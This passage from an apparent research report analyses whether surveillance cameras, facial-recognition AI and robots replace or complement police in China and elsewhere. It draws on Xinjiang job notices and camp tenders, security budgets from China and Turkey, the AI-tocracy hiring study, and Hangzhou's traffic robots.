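Across Xinjiang, investment in information technology and telecommunications also rose from 5.1 billion renminbi in 2013 to 13.6 billion in 2016, just as police recruitment began increasing rapidly. These figures include civilian projects. Economists call machines and workers complements when more of one raises the need for the other, and substitutes when machines do work that people did before. In Xinjiang, technology and police look more like complements.

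Baimurat, a Kazakh who worked as an auxiliary in Qitai county before fleeing to Kazakhstan, described the work in an interview that ChinaFile recounts. At first he watched camera feeds in a police station, where staff who missed an alert were punished. Later he stopped pedestrians and drivers and connected their phones to a scanner that searched for signs of religious or political activity. In early 2018 he helped handcuff about 600 detainees and put them on buses. With the equipment, officers could find more suspects than they could have found alone, but people still had to stop, search and take away those suspects.

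Some of the new jobs existed only because of the equipment. Xinjiang first advertised for video surveillance staff in 2014 and for internet surveillance staff in 2015. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 cameras and about 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. Even if they had all worked at once, each would have had about 160 cameras to watch, so most of the footage must have gone unwatched or been left to software. But by another estimate, 86,000 people patrolled and managed the city's surveillance districts. Officials claimed "complete coverage" of the region, which Zenz and Leibold considered an exaggeration because so much of the work still depended on auxiliaries.

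Chen's campaign could have driven the growth in both machines and staff, so the two growing together does not prove that the machines caused the hiring. Without cameras, Xinjiang might have needed even more police. The job notices can only show that the total number of people the state relied on did not fall as it added equipment.

Many of those people belonged to the groups the state was repressing. In three auxiliary recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83.2 percent of those hired were Uyghurs, though the sample is small and unrepresentative. The average advertised wage in 2017 was about 4,700 renminbi a month, which was good pay for people with little education. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, interpret the hiring as a way to win over poor Uyghurs while getting them to police their own communities. A government that mainly wanted to avoid relying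 on people who might refuse orders would have had an obvious reason not to hire so many Uyghurs.

The authorities tried to make refusal difficult. Several sources told Zenz that police from ethnic minorities could not freely resign and that superiors threatened those who tried with re-education. Baimurat said his bosses made the same threat. He also described how disloyal staff were caught on camera. One detainee he handcuffed was a former auxiliary. A coworker told him that this auxiliary had failed to report a note on a prison floor that read "get me out of here". Baimurat said another auxiliary disappeared after giving a Uyghur detainee a cigarette. Byler confirmed details of Baimurat's story through an intermediary, but the account of these incidents is still Baimurat's alone, and some of it is secondhand.

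If the account is right, cameras can help a ruler control his police without replacing any of them. This does not meet the definition of loyalty-replacing automation, because the state came to need the cooperation of more people, but it still makes it more dangerous for police to refuse orders. Purchase records are a poor way to detect this, because a tender for cameras covering every corner of a camp looks the same whether officials want to watch the detainees, the guards or both.

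### Denials, criticism and leaked files

At first the Chinese government denied that the camps existed. In February 2018 its consul general in Kazakhstan said "we do not have such an idea in China", and in May the foreign ministry said it "had not heard" of the situation. Officials later described the camps as vocational centers whose students were free to leave. In 2019 Xinjiang's governor said that everyone in them had "graduated". That same year a large new detention facility was built in Shawan. An architect who studied satellite images for ChinaFile estimated that it could hold 7,000 to 20,000 people.

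The denials are hard to reconcile with the tenders, but the tenders do not show how many people the camps held. Zenz's estimate of just over one million relied instead on a table, reportedly leaked by Xinjiang's police and published by an exiled Uyghur media organization in Istanbul, that listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. For cities missing from the table, Zenz assumed that 5 or 10 percent of Muslim adults were in camps. He acknowledged that the result was only as reliable as its sources, and gave a range from several hundred thousand to just over a million. He also extrapolated that there might be about 1,200 facilities by assuming one in every county and township.

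Critics, including the Chinese government, also object to Zenz's affiliations. He was a lecturer at the European School of Culture and Theology in Germany when he did this research, and later joined the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anticommunist organization in Washington. A reader who distrusts him can still look up the listed tenders that remain online and measure the buildings in satellite images. The detainee estimate requires much more trust because it depends on his assumptions and an anonymous leak.

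Later leaks supported Zenz's main findings. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, which included a classified order to run the centers much like prisons. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) analyzed a larger leak of tens of thousands of files that a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. The files contained photographs of 2,884 people whose detention Zenz could confirm. From spreadsheets covering almost everyone in Konashahar, the county where he had matched a tender to satellite images, he estimated that between 12.3 and 12.7 percent of adults from non-Han ethnic groups were in camps, detention centers or prisons in 2018.

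Zenz's 2018 study gave a figure of 12.3 percent for Kashgar, which includes Konashahar, and two neighboring prefectures. The two figures match less closely than they seem to, because the earlier one covered only re-education camps and the population printed beside it would make the rate about 15.6 percent. The police files therefore support internment on roughly the scale he described, but only for one county, and they do not confirm the regional total.

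The files also contain speeches in which senior officials demanded that guards be ready to shoot anyone who tried to escape. These demands suggest that force in the camps still depended on people's willingness to use it.

Zenz checked the files partly against construction tenders and satellite images, and a group of 13 media outlets did its own checks. He conceded that a forger could have used public documents to make false files look consistent, but thought only the Chinese government could have fabricated so many photographs and records.

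### How much warning the records gave

The job notices gave an early warning of the police build-up. Notices from 2014 showed the shift toward large numbers of auxiliaries. Zenz and Leibold wrote about the build-up in *Foreign Affairs* on 23 December 2016 and published a more detailed analysis on 14 March 2017, a few weeks before mass detentions began. In the March article they analysed policing and surveillance but did not predict the camps.

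The tenders gave much less advance warning. The published list has only five from before March 2017, and the four with prices total less than 5 million renminbi. Even someone who knew the phrase "transformation through education" could have assumed they were for small local programs like those Xinjiang had run since 2014. The number of tenders rose sharply at about the same time as the detentions.

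After that, the main delay came from finding and interpreting the records. Payzawat's tender for a 103-million-renminbi facility appeared on 11 April 2017, but the list came out only in May 2018. Reporters had visited the region by then. In The Wire China's *Josh Chin Liza Lin on How China Developed its All-Seeing Surveillance State* (2022), the Wall Street Journal's reporters credit BuzzFeed with first connecting the surveillance to re-education, shortly before their own story. In this case the tenders were more useful for confirming what witnesses said than for giving early warning.

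Researchers are still finding such records. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes a 2024 contract for facial recognition hardware and computer chips at a vocational school run by the Production and Construction Corps, where the system tracks students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2016 | Lopnur county issues the earliest tender on the list, for a small re-education facility |
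| August 2016 | Chen Quanguo takes office and police recruitment accelerates |
| 23 December 2016 | Zenz and Leibold write about Xinjiang's police recruitment in Foreign Affairs |
| 14 March 2017 | Zenz and Leibold publish a detailed analysis of police job notices |
| March and April 2017 | Camp tenders multiply and mass detentions begin |
| 21 September 2017 | Zenz and Leibold report 90,866 advertised security jobs in one year |
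| Late 2017 | BuzzFeed and then the Wall Street Journal link surveillance to re-education |
| February 2018 | A Chinese diplomat denies that the camps exist |
| May 2018 | The Jamestown Foundation publishes the list of tenders |
| 26 September 2018 | A US House subcommittee receives Zenz's testimony |
| November 2019 | News organizations publish the first leaked internal documents |
| October and December 2020 | ChinaFile publishes its findings on Shawan |
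| 2022 | Zenz and a group of media outlets publish the Xinjiang Police Files |
| May 2026 | C4ADS reports on the 2024 school contract |

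## What security budgets show about staff and machines

Counting job notices works only where the authorities advertise jobs online, and researchers cannot directly compare a number of jobs with a contract for cameras. Budgets record officers, cameras and buildings all in money, so researchers can work out what share of a force's spending goes to staff and whether that share is shrinking.

### The personnel share

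The personnel share is the part of a security force's spending that goes to the people who work for it:

personnel share = wages and benefits ÷ total spending

A fall in this share looks like automation. When machines take over work from officers, the force needs fewer officers, so it spends less on wages and more on equipment. Both changes lower the share, so a ruler who was replacing police with machines would probably leave this pattern in the accounts.

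The share of a security budget spent on wages can fall for many reasons besides automation. The wage bill is the number of staff multiplied by their average pay, and total spending includes police stations, fuel and uniforms as well as machines, so a pay cut or a new headquarters can also lower the share. Of these figures, only the number of staff bears on how many people could refuse an order, and the wage share does not measure it directly.

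A hypothetical police force spends 80 million on wages and benefits, 12 million on equipment and 8 million on construction. The next year it spends 90 million on wages and benefits, 20 million on equipment and 90 million on construction. The personnel share of its budget falls from 80 to 45 percent, even though personnel spending rises by 12.5 percent. If average pay stays the same, the force now has 12.5 percent more people who could refuse orders.

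Suppose instead that the same force had replaced staff by cutting its wage bill to 60 million and spending the savings on machines. At constant pay, it would have lost a quarter of its staff, but the wage share of its budget would have fallen only to 60 percent. That drop is smaller than in the first case, so anyone judging by its size would wrongly conclude that the first case was the one in which machines replaced staff.

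| | Starting budget | Building boom | Replacing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Equipment | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Construction | 8 | 90 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Personnel share | 80% | 45% | 60% |
| Personnel share without construction | 87% | 82% | 65% |

Leaving out construction puts the two cases in the right order, but changes in pay can still offset changes in staffing. A force that dismissed a fifth of its officers and gave the rest a 25 percent raise would have the same wage bill as before. The share is therefore much more useful alongside a headcount.

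### Testing an official story against the accounts

Xinjiang's domestic security spending rose 92.8 percent, from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017. The figures come from Zenz's 2018 article *China's Domestic Security Spending*, in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. In Chinese budgets, domestic security covers courts, prosecutors and prisons as well as police.

By late 2018 officials were saying that the camps gave job training to people who had committed minor offenses. In China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, Zenz tested this claim by working out which budget lines should have grown if it were true. Spending should have risen on vocational education, to fund a large training program, and on prosecutors and courts, which would have had many more minor offenders to handle.

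Vocational spending and spending on the courts both fell in 2017. Prosecutors received only slightly more, although spending on prisons doubled. Spending growth was concentrated in five other budget lines: social stability management, detention centers, the justice system, and two vague categories, "other public security" and "other domestic security". In China, the justice system is separate from the courts and had run an earlier system of re-education through labor.

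Together these five lines grew by 213 percent, or nearly 20 billion yuan, which is about 70 percent of the whole increase. The five lines also pay for things other than security construction, so the 213 percent is not a measure of growth in construction alone. The evidence linking them to construction comes from the accounts of ten counties with large Muslim populations, where they covered 98.9 percent of spending on security buildings.

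Zenz also compared those ten counties with four where Muslims made up less than 35 percent of the population. In 2016 the two groups spent almost the same per person on the five lines, 275 and 272 yuan. In 2017 the counties with more Muslims spent 1,191 yuan and the others 349. Fourteen counties is a small sample, but a general modernization of policing across Xinjiang would not explain this gap.

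The comparison is good evidence of who paid for the camps but weaker evidence of what happened inside them, since police could have paid for some teaching out of their own budget. Some spending also fell outside the expected budget categories. Ruoqiang county spent 6 million yuan on re-education buildings from its budget for urban and rural community affairs, then removed the figures from its website. Still, the vocational education system clearly did not build the camps, because in nine of the ten counties it spent just 4.7 million yuan on construction of any kind.

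Zenz checked his reading of the budget against employment figures. According to official reports, 57,800 poor people found work in 2016 and 58,500 in 2017, an increase too small to suggest a huge new training program.

### Why Xinjiang's share could fall during a hiring drive

The share of Xinjiang's security spending that went to personnel almost certainly fell in 2017. Police wages and benefits make up most of "administrative operations", the budget line that usually dominates Chinese police spending, and Zenz found that this line added little to the increase in security spending. Yet the authorities were advertising tens of thousands of security jobs in a recruitment drive at the time.

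The two findings are compatible because auxiliary police were cheap. If Xinjiang hired about 54,000 of them at 4,700 yuan a month, their pay for a full year would be about 3 billion yuan, or 11 percent of the increase in the security budget. Some of that pay may also have been recorded under other budget lines. A hiring campaign large enough to transform policing in the region could therefore be hard to detect in the accounts next to the cost of new facilities.

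Construction and other capital investment made up 71.4 percent of "other public security" spending in Zenz's sample of counties, and 66.8 percent of "other domestic security". These percentages combine buildings with other capital, which could include cameras, so they can't show how much Xinjiang spent on machines. But most of the money in the camp tenders was for buildings, so the region looks much more like the invented building boom than the force that replaced its staff. Xinjiang was hiring police faster than ever at the time, though someone who saw only the falling share could have concluded that it was automating them.

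### What counts as staff and what counts as a machine

Even with a detailed budget, an analyst must choose which items to count when calculating the personnel share. The Dongcheng branch of the Dongguan police (2026), which runs four police stations in an industrial city in southern China, published a budget of 512.7 million yuan for 2026. Wages and benefits account for 376.2 million yuan of it, a personnel share of 73 percent.

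The branch also budgeted 25.7 million yuan for labor fees, which it lists under goods and services with electricity and uniforms. Adding these fees, along with pensions and other payments to individuals, raises the share to almost 80 percent. The budget doesn't identify who receives the labor fees. If they go to contract workers who help the police, those workers should be counted among the people who could refuse. In that case, moving staff onto such contracts would lower the share that excludes these fees without reducing the number of people involved.

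Spending on machines is just as easy to miss. The branch's capital spending is 7.7 million yuan, or 1.5 percent of the budget, including some for building work and vehicles. But it planned to spend 12.4 million yuan on leasing specialized equipment and 13 million on maintaining it, and the budget also lists both amounts under goods and services. A police force that rents its camera system can depend heavily on machines while its capital budget stays small.

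Machines replacing officers could explain the changes in this budget, but a local government short of money explains them at least as well. The budget is 7.09 percent smaller than the year before, and the first reason the branch gave is a decline in staff. It also said that some information technology projects were intended to save police labor costs, and it budgeted a small subsidy for reassigning community auxiliary police. But the projects cost 5.4 million yuan, about 1 percent of the budget, and the branch also attributed the smaller budget to general cost-cutting and fewer projects. Spending on outsourced work fell by 30 percent. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which jobs disappeared and whether the new systems now do that work.

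### A steady share in Turkey

Turkey's national police separate staff and capital spending more clearly in their published figures. The Emniyet Genel Müdürlüğü's *2025 Performans Programı* (2025), the force's annual plan, lists a budget of 416.4 billion lira for 2025. Wages take 302.2 billion and the employer's social security contributions 38.2 billion, so personnel account for about 82 percent of the budget. The plan's estimate for 2026 implies the same share.

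The force's mid-year financial report, the *2024 Yılı Kurumsal Mali Durum ve Beklentiler Raporu* (2024), uses the same categories for earlier years. The table combines the two documents but leaves out a small category of transfers, so the first three columns add up to slightly less than the total.

| Billion lira | Staff | Goods and services | Capital | Total | Personnel share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
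| 2023, spent | 134.7 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 163.2 | 82.5% |
| 2024, budget | 252.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 305.5 | 82.6% |
| January to June 2024, spent | 133.4 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 147.4 | 90.5% |
| 2025, budget | 340.4 | 40.5 | 35.4 | 416.4 | 81.7% |
| 2026, estimate | 395.7 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 483.9 | 81.8% |

The Turkish police's 2024 capital budget was more than three times their 2023 capital spending. The personnel share barely changed because the staff budget nearly doubled. Inflation in Turkey was very high, so neither increase shows how many officers or machines the force gained. Neither the rise in capital nor the steady personnel share is enough on its own to show whether the police re-equipped on a large scale.

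In the row for the first half of 2024, staff costs made up more than 90 percent of spending because the police pay wages every month but had used less than 10 percent of the capital budget by June. In 2023, the staff share also was higher at mid-year, at 87 percent, than in December, when it was 82.5 percent. Comparing a half-year account with a full-year budget would therefore falsely suggest a shift toward machines. Budgets also record plans, and a force that fails to spend its capital budget will depend more on staff than it intended.

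Buildings are again a large part of capital spending. The police construction department accounts for 16.1 billion of the 35.4 billion lira in the 2025 capital budget, or 45 percent. The 2024 report is more detailed, listing 12.1 billion lira for new construction and 9.6 billion for buying manufactured goods. The manufactured goods category is closer to what a researcher would want, but it still combines drones with patrol cars and office furniture.

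The purchases that matter most for loyalty may be too small to visibly change the personnel share. The 2025 plan lists 21 police drones, six of them armed, and 62,828 road vehicles. Spending an extra 416 million lira on armed drones would lower the personnel share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Davidson suggests that a small automated unit could be enough to use force in a crisis. If so, a ruler could acquire one without visibly changing the balance between wages and equipment. A steady personnel share is therefore weak evidence that the state is not replacing staff with machines.

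### When the accounts change and the force doesn't

National totals are harder to interpret because they seldom separate staff from equipment. In *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that how China spends its domestic security money matters as well as how much it spends. The article covers spending from 1992 to 2012, and Greitens has since extended the series to 2022.

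China's official domestic security spending doubled from 711.2 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022. The rest of the government's budget grew at about the same pace, so security's share of the budget went from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that the government was giving security a higher priority, and it is no evidence of automation, because the published figures are broken down by organization. The share of domestic security spending that went to the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, rose from 50 to 57 percent, but the breakdown doesn't show how much of that money paid for officers.

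Many reports on China's security budget use a figure that covers only the central government. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) gives central public security spending as 243.8 billion yuan, less than 1 percent of all government spending that year. Local governments pay for most policing. Their share was 86 percent in 2022, and if it was similar in 2025, the national total was about 1.7 trillion yuan. In 2018 the ministry's report gave the national figure only as a percentage in a chart label, from which Zenz calculated that China spent 1.24 trillion yuan in 2017.

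Scholars also disagree about what the official total includes. Greitens treats the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, as outside the total, but Zenz found lines for state security in several provincial budgets and treats the ministry's domestic work as included. Zenz says the total leaves out billions of dollars spent on surveillance technology and security-related urban management. Omitting the technology would make the police look more dependent on staff than they are.

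In Greitens's series, recorded spending on the paramilitary People's Armed Police fell 40 percent in one year, from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019. This is the most misleading change in the series, because it could easily be taken as striking evidence that a ruler was replacing armed men with machines.

A reorganization likely explains the apparent cut. In 2018 the government moved the border defense and guard units to the Ministry of Public Security, whose share of security spending rose as the armed police's share fell. It also moved firefighting and forestry units to a new Ministry of Emergency Management, which is outside the domestic security budget. That ministry's 2019 spending would offset about half of the cut.

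The official table puts armed police spending in 2019 at 118.7 percent of the 2018 level. This contradicts the published totals for the two years, which is a good reason to suspect that the category changed to cover different units. If the percentage compares the same units in both years, those units cost about 104 billion yuan in 2018, and their budget grew by nearly a fifth in 2019. Roughly half of the 2018 total would then have belonged to units that moved elsewhere.

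The effect could be even larger in a single city. In *Corralling the People's Armed Police*, published in China Brief, Zenz found that firefighting made up 98.2 percent of Kashgar's spending on the armed police in 2016. Moving the firefighters to another ministry would remove almost all of that spending from the armed police budget without withdrawing any of the troops who patrolled the city.

Those troops were missing from Kashgar's accounts because the central government paid for nearly all of them. Beijing spent about 130 billion yuan on the armed police in 2016. Zenz estimated that 80 percent of this went to the internal security troops, who numbered about 800,000 nationally, and that 80,000 to 160,000 of them were in Xinjiang. On those assumptions, the central government spent 10 to 20 billion yuan on troops in Xinjiang, while the region itself spent 1.5 billion on the armed police.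 The troop numbers are uncertain, and the upper figure depends partly on an anecdotal account. But even the lower spending estimate equals a third of Xinjiang's security budget that year. A personnel share calculated from the regional budget would therefore leave out most of the soldiers whose refusal to obey a ruler has most reason to fear.

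## Whether buying AI reduced police hiring in Chinese cities

Comparing AI purchases with police hiring across many places avoids some of the problems with budgets, because it counts recruits instead of money. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of AI and political control, includes such a comparison for China. It uses government contracts, news reports of unrest and police job listings from 2013 to 2020. Police forces that bought more facial recognition AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

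This looks like substitution, the opposite of the mass hiring in Xinjiang. But the hiring result is a minor part of the study, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the main findings.

### How the study identified AI purchases

The researchers used a database of Chinese companies to list 7,837 firms that make facial recognition AI, then matched the list against 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one matched contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system to cover at least 30 million people.

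A contract counted as AI if the winning supplier was on the list of AI firms. An order for plain cameras from Hikvision, which is on the list, could therefore count, while a facial recognition system bought through a reseller might not. If these errors are unrelated to unrest or hiring, they mostly make real effects look smaller.

The category of "public security" buyers was broad too. It included police departments, border control and the Party's political and legal commissions, but also offices that run "smart city" projects, some of which may only manage traffic.

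The article's counts are inconsistent. Its summary statistics give averages for 8,167 observations, each covering one prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county, usually a city and its surrounding area) in one quarter of a year. Multiplying those averages by 8,167 should give roughly the totals in the text, but it doesn't.

| | Total in the text | Total implied by the averages |
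|---|---|---|
| Public security AI contracts | 28,023 | about 13,800 |
| Other government AI contracts | 6,557 | about 18,700 |
| All AI contracts | 34,580 | about 32,500 |
| Unrest events | 9,267 | about 19,800 |

The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial and central government. This omission could lower both contract counts, but it can't nearly triple the second one. Since the overall totals differ by only 6 percent, a likelier explanation is that the averages use a narrower definition of public security, which moves about 12,000 contracts from one category to the other. The smart city offices are obvious candidates for reclassification. Beraja and colleagues tried a narrower definition, but only when studying how much software the suppliers wrote. The gap in unrest events is harder to explain.

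None of this reverses a finding. It does mean that converting the study's results into numbers of contracts or events gives only rough figures.

### Purchases followed unrest

The unrest data come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. The events are protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). Threats are the largest group and protests make up only about a quarter of the total, so much of the recorded unrest involved no crowd for police to confront. Censorship could distort the data, but the researchers found similar levels of unrest in counts from Radio Free Asia, and they argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest.

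The basic regression can be written in words:

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect absorbs lasting differences between places, such as Shanghai's greater wealth. The quarter effect absorbs changes that affect the whole country at once, such as a fall in the price of cameras. The controls allow for differences in local income, population and tax revenue. With these accounted for, β shows whether a prefecture bought more AI than usual after more unrest than usual.

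When unrest was one standard deviation higher, AI purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies.) Based on the summary statistics, 18 extra unrest events preceded roughly 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases of surveillance cameras rose about twice as much, by 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations.

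Something else could have driven both unrest and purchases. If a large factory closed, for example, workers might protest while the provincial government sent extra money for policing. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition software three months later. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather helps to explain, the unrest probably caused them.

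This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if the weather predicts unrest. The researchers took 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and combined them with each other and with a marker for whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They included the marker because good weather won't produce a protest if nobody is ready to protest. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. With this method the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

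The larger estimate, 0.38, is partly due to chance. The researchers ran LASSO on random splits of the data, and the published figure comes from one set of splits. When they repeated the analysis with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, and the published figure was higher than about 87 percent of the results. An effect of 0.20 to 0.24 is therefore a better summary, and it still supports the claim that unrest leads to purchases.

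Tenders are a poor predictor of unrest because purchases were only slightly higher before it, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. In MIT's *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja describes the same sequence, in which local police and other agencies buy after unrest occurs. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in international trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, with autocracies and weak democracies especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. A jump in purchases caused by unrest may still show how a government is preparing for the next crisis.

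### Whether the AI made unrest less likely

Places with more unrest buy more AI, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. The study instead measured how much unrest rose when the weather favored it, and whether it rose less in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI.

One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and on protests alone by about a third. When police had bought both AI and cameras, Beraja and colleagues say the effect fell by half, though their coefficients imply a drop of 62 to 70 percent. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, which suggests that the software mattered. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

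Still, prefectures did not acquire AI at random, and police that buy a lot of it may also be better informed or more aggressive in other ways. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result, but that rules out only one alternative explanation. The estimates for AI and cameras together also show that, in average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The equipment is linked to less unrest only when the weather is clearly more favorable to protest than average. The most likely reason is that places prone to unrest bought the most equipment, which is the problem the weather method was meant to avoid.

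If the effect is real, AI can help a ruler without replacing police or soldiers. A government that identifies protesters early, or scares them into staying home, less often has to order police or soldiers to use force, which gives them fewer chances to refuse. But if a crowd gathers anyway, the ruler still needs them to use force against it.

The contracts also strengthened the suppliers. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Among firms that won their first contract after high unrest, those whose contract was with the police were also about three times as likely to start exporting as those whose contract was with another kind of agency.

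At least one public security contract went to each of 1,095 firms, so no single company could easily have withheld facial recognition from the Chinese police as a whole. But a police force that has already built its system around one company's software may have much less choice of supplier.

### Fewer recruits and more desk jobs

The researchers measured police hiring with listings from OffCN Education Technology, a private company that serves people seeking public sector jobs. The listings show how many positions each police department advertised and filled each year. They contain about 15,500 different job descriptions. The researchers sorted the 2,000 most common by hand into field jobs, such as street patrol, and office jobs, then used keywords to sort the rest.

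In the study's online appendix, an increase of one standard deviation in AI contracts was associated with a decrease of 0.072 standard deviations in police hires a year later. The average prefecture hired 59 people a year, with a standard deviation of 85, so this is about six fewer recruits, or 10 percent. The share of new recruits in office jobs rose by 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points, from an average of about 44 percent.

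These numbers fit substitution quite well. A prefecture that would have hired 26 people for offices and 33 for the field would instead hire about 26 and 27. Nearly the whole reduction would be in field jobs, as Beraja and colleagues expected. They reasoned that AI can do some of the work of patrol officers, but that office staff still have to analyze what it finds.

The fall in hiring is uncertain, however. The article's main text calls it significant, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer recruits to a very slight increase. Even that interval may be too narrow. The researchers clustered standard errors by prefecture in the unrest regressions, to account for the fact that a city's figures in different years are not independent, but they did not do so for hiring. Clustering often widens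 the interval, which here already includes zero. The shift toward office jobs is statistically stronger, though its standard errors are not clustered either.

It is also unclear that the AI caused the change. The hiring analysis does not use the weather method, and it controls only for local revenue and population, along with the prefecture and year effects. At least two other explanations would produce the same pattern:

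- Police may have hired extra staff right after unrest, when they were also buying AI. Hiring would then look low a year later simply because it had returned to normal.
- A department that knew it would have fewer positions to fill may have bought AI to cope. The shortage of staff would then have caused the purchase.

In the second explanation, machines still do work that people would have done, but the department would have shrunk anyway. Checking hiring in the years before each purchase would help separate these explanations from the researchers' own. They ran such a check for unrest and AI purchases, but the appendix does not include one for hiring.

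### The police missing from the hiring data

The appendix does not say whether the job listings include auxiliary police, the contract staff who made up most of Xinjiang's recruits, but most auxiliaries appear to be missing. The data average 59 hires across 2,672 observations, each covering one prefecture in one year, which comes to about 158,000 hires nationwide over the entire period. Zenz and Leibold's job notices indicate that Xinjiang alone, with less than 2 percent of China's population, hired about 54,000 auxiliaries in a single year, so a national dataset that included auxiliaries should be far larger.

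This is the most serious gap in the evidence on whether AI replaces police. A department that hired six fewer regular officers and twenty more auxiliaries would appear in these data to be replacing people with machines, even though it relied on more people than before. Hiring auxiliaries could also explain the shift to office jobs, if departments left patrols to them and kept regular positions for skilled staff.

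Xinjiang has little influence on the results. Its regional government signed almost 40 percent of the region's public security AI contracts, and the main analysis excludes contracts at that level. The best statistical test of whether AI replaced police therefore only partly covers the region where China added both fastest.

Even for regular officers, the size of a force depends on departures as well as hiring, and the study has no data on departures. The effect on hiring is also small relative to the number of officers already employed. Zenz and Leibold estimated that China had 212 police per 100,000 people, which would give a prefecture of four million about 8,500 officers. If it hired six fewer people every year for a decade, its force would be less than 1 percent smaller than it otherwise would have been.

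Research on private employers has also found a difference between AI's effects on hiring and on total employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, used nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 onward. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI cut their hiring for non-AI jobs as they adopted it, much as Chinese police forces seem to have done. But across occupations and industries, the effect on employment was too small to detect. These were mostly ordinary businesses, so the study shows that the pattern is plausible but provides limited evidence about police.

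Other evidence from China suggests that surveillance complements police rather than replacing them. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance increased arrests of political activists and local spending on public security, while spending on public goods fell. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its real opponents can target them and do less to keep everyone else content. This does not directly contradict the hiring result, because spending can rise while recruitment falls. But police have to carry out the arrests, so a government that uses surveillance to arrest more activists may need more police, or more work from the police it has.

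### Whether replacing a patrol removes a possible refusal

If the hiring result is correct, and cameras with facial recognition did replace some patrol officers, they replaced people who could have refused in small ways. An officer who recognizes a wanted neighbor in the street can pretend not to notice, which a camera can't do. To that extent, a machine now does something that used to need a person's consent, which is the first condition of loyalty-replacing automation.

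The second condition is that fewer people are in a position to refuse, and the evidence for it is thin. As in Xinjiang, people still have to detain whoever the camera recognizes. The analysts at the new desks can also ignore an alert or delete a record, although their supervisors may find that easier to detect than a patrol officer looking away. The study offers no evidence on the third condition, whether fewer people now hold control.

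The hiring figures also leave out the People's Armed Police and the army, which a ruler relies on against large crowds. Even if a Chinese city had stopped hiring patrol officers between 2013 and 2019, its leaders would still have needed the same troops to put down an uprising.

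## Current purchases of patrol robots, drones, border machines and crowd-control equipment

The AI contracts in Beraja and colleagues' study date from 2013 to 2019 and are mostly for facial recognition, which can identify people but not approach them. By 2026, some Chinese police forces were also using robots on the street and paying companies to fly drones for them.

News reports often leave unclear whether these machines have been shown at a trade fair, ordered, delivered or put into regular use. Only regular use can change how many people the police need.

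### Traffic robots in Hangzhou

The clearest case of regular use is in the eastern city of Hangzhou, where 15 wheeled robots began directing traffic on 1 May 2026, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). They signal with their arms in time with the traffic lights and give pedestrians directions. Their cameras and radar detect riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and people crossing on red. They have no guns and no power of arrest, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

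When a robot detects a violation, it issues a reminder to correct it. If the person ignores three reminders, the system saves the evidence and sends it to a traffic police warning center. The robots move between preset positions without remote control, and officers can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

A Hangzhou robot therefore automatically selects whom to warn, but cannot make anyone obey. It reports every rider who ignores it three times, which removes the small chance that an officer at the roadside would let the rider go. Neither article describes what staff at the warning center do with the reports, so a person may still decide whether to impose a penalty.

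Chen Sanchuan, a deputy squadron head who works alongside one of the robots, told People's Daily that they take over routine work and let officers concentrate on accidents and emergencies. The robots replace officers in particular tasks, but this doesn't show that Hangzhou needs fewer police, since the officers move to other work.

The robots had accumulated 647.7 hours of service by late June, but it is unclear whether that is the total for all 15 or the time the squad as a whole was on duty. The first would mean that each robot worked less than an hour a day. The second would mean that the robots were out for more than 11 hours a day, which fits the 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. schedule that the manufacturer, SUPCON, gave Reuters. In August SUPCON reported nearly 50 robots in about eight cities and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify SUPCON's figures on the robots'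 results.

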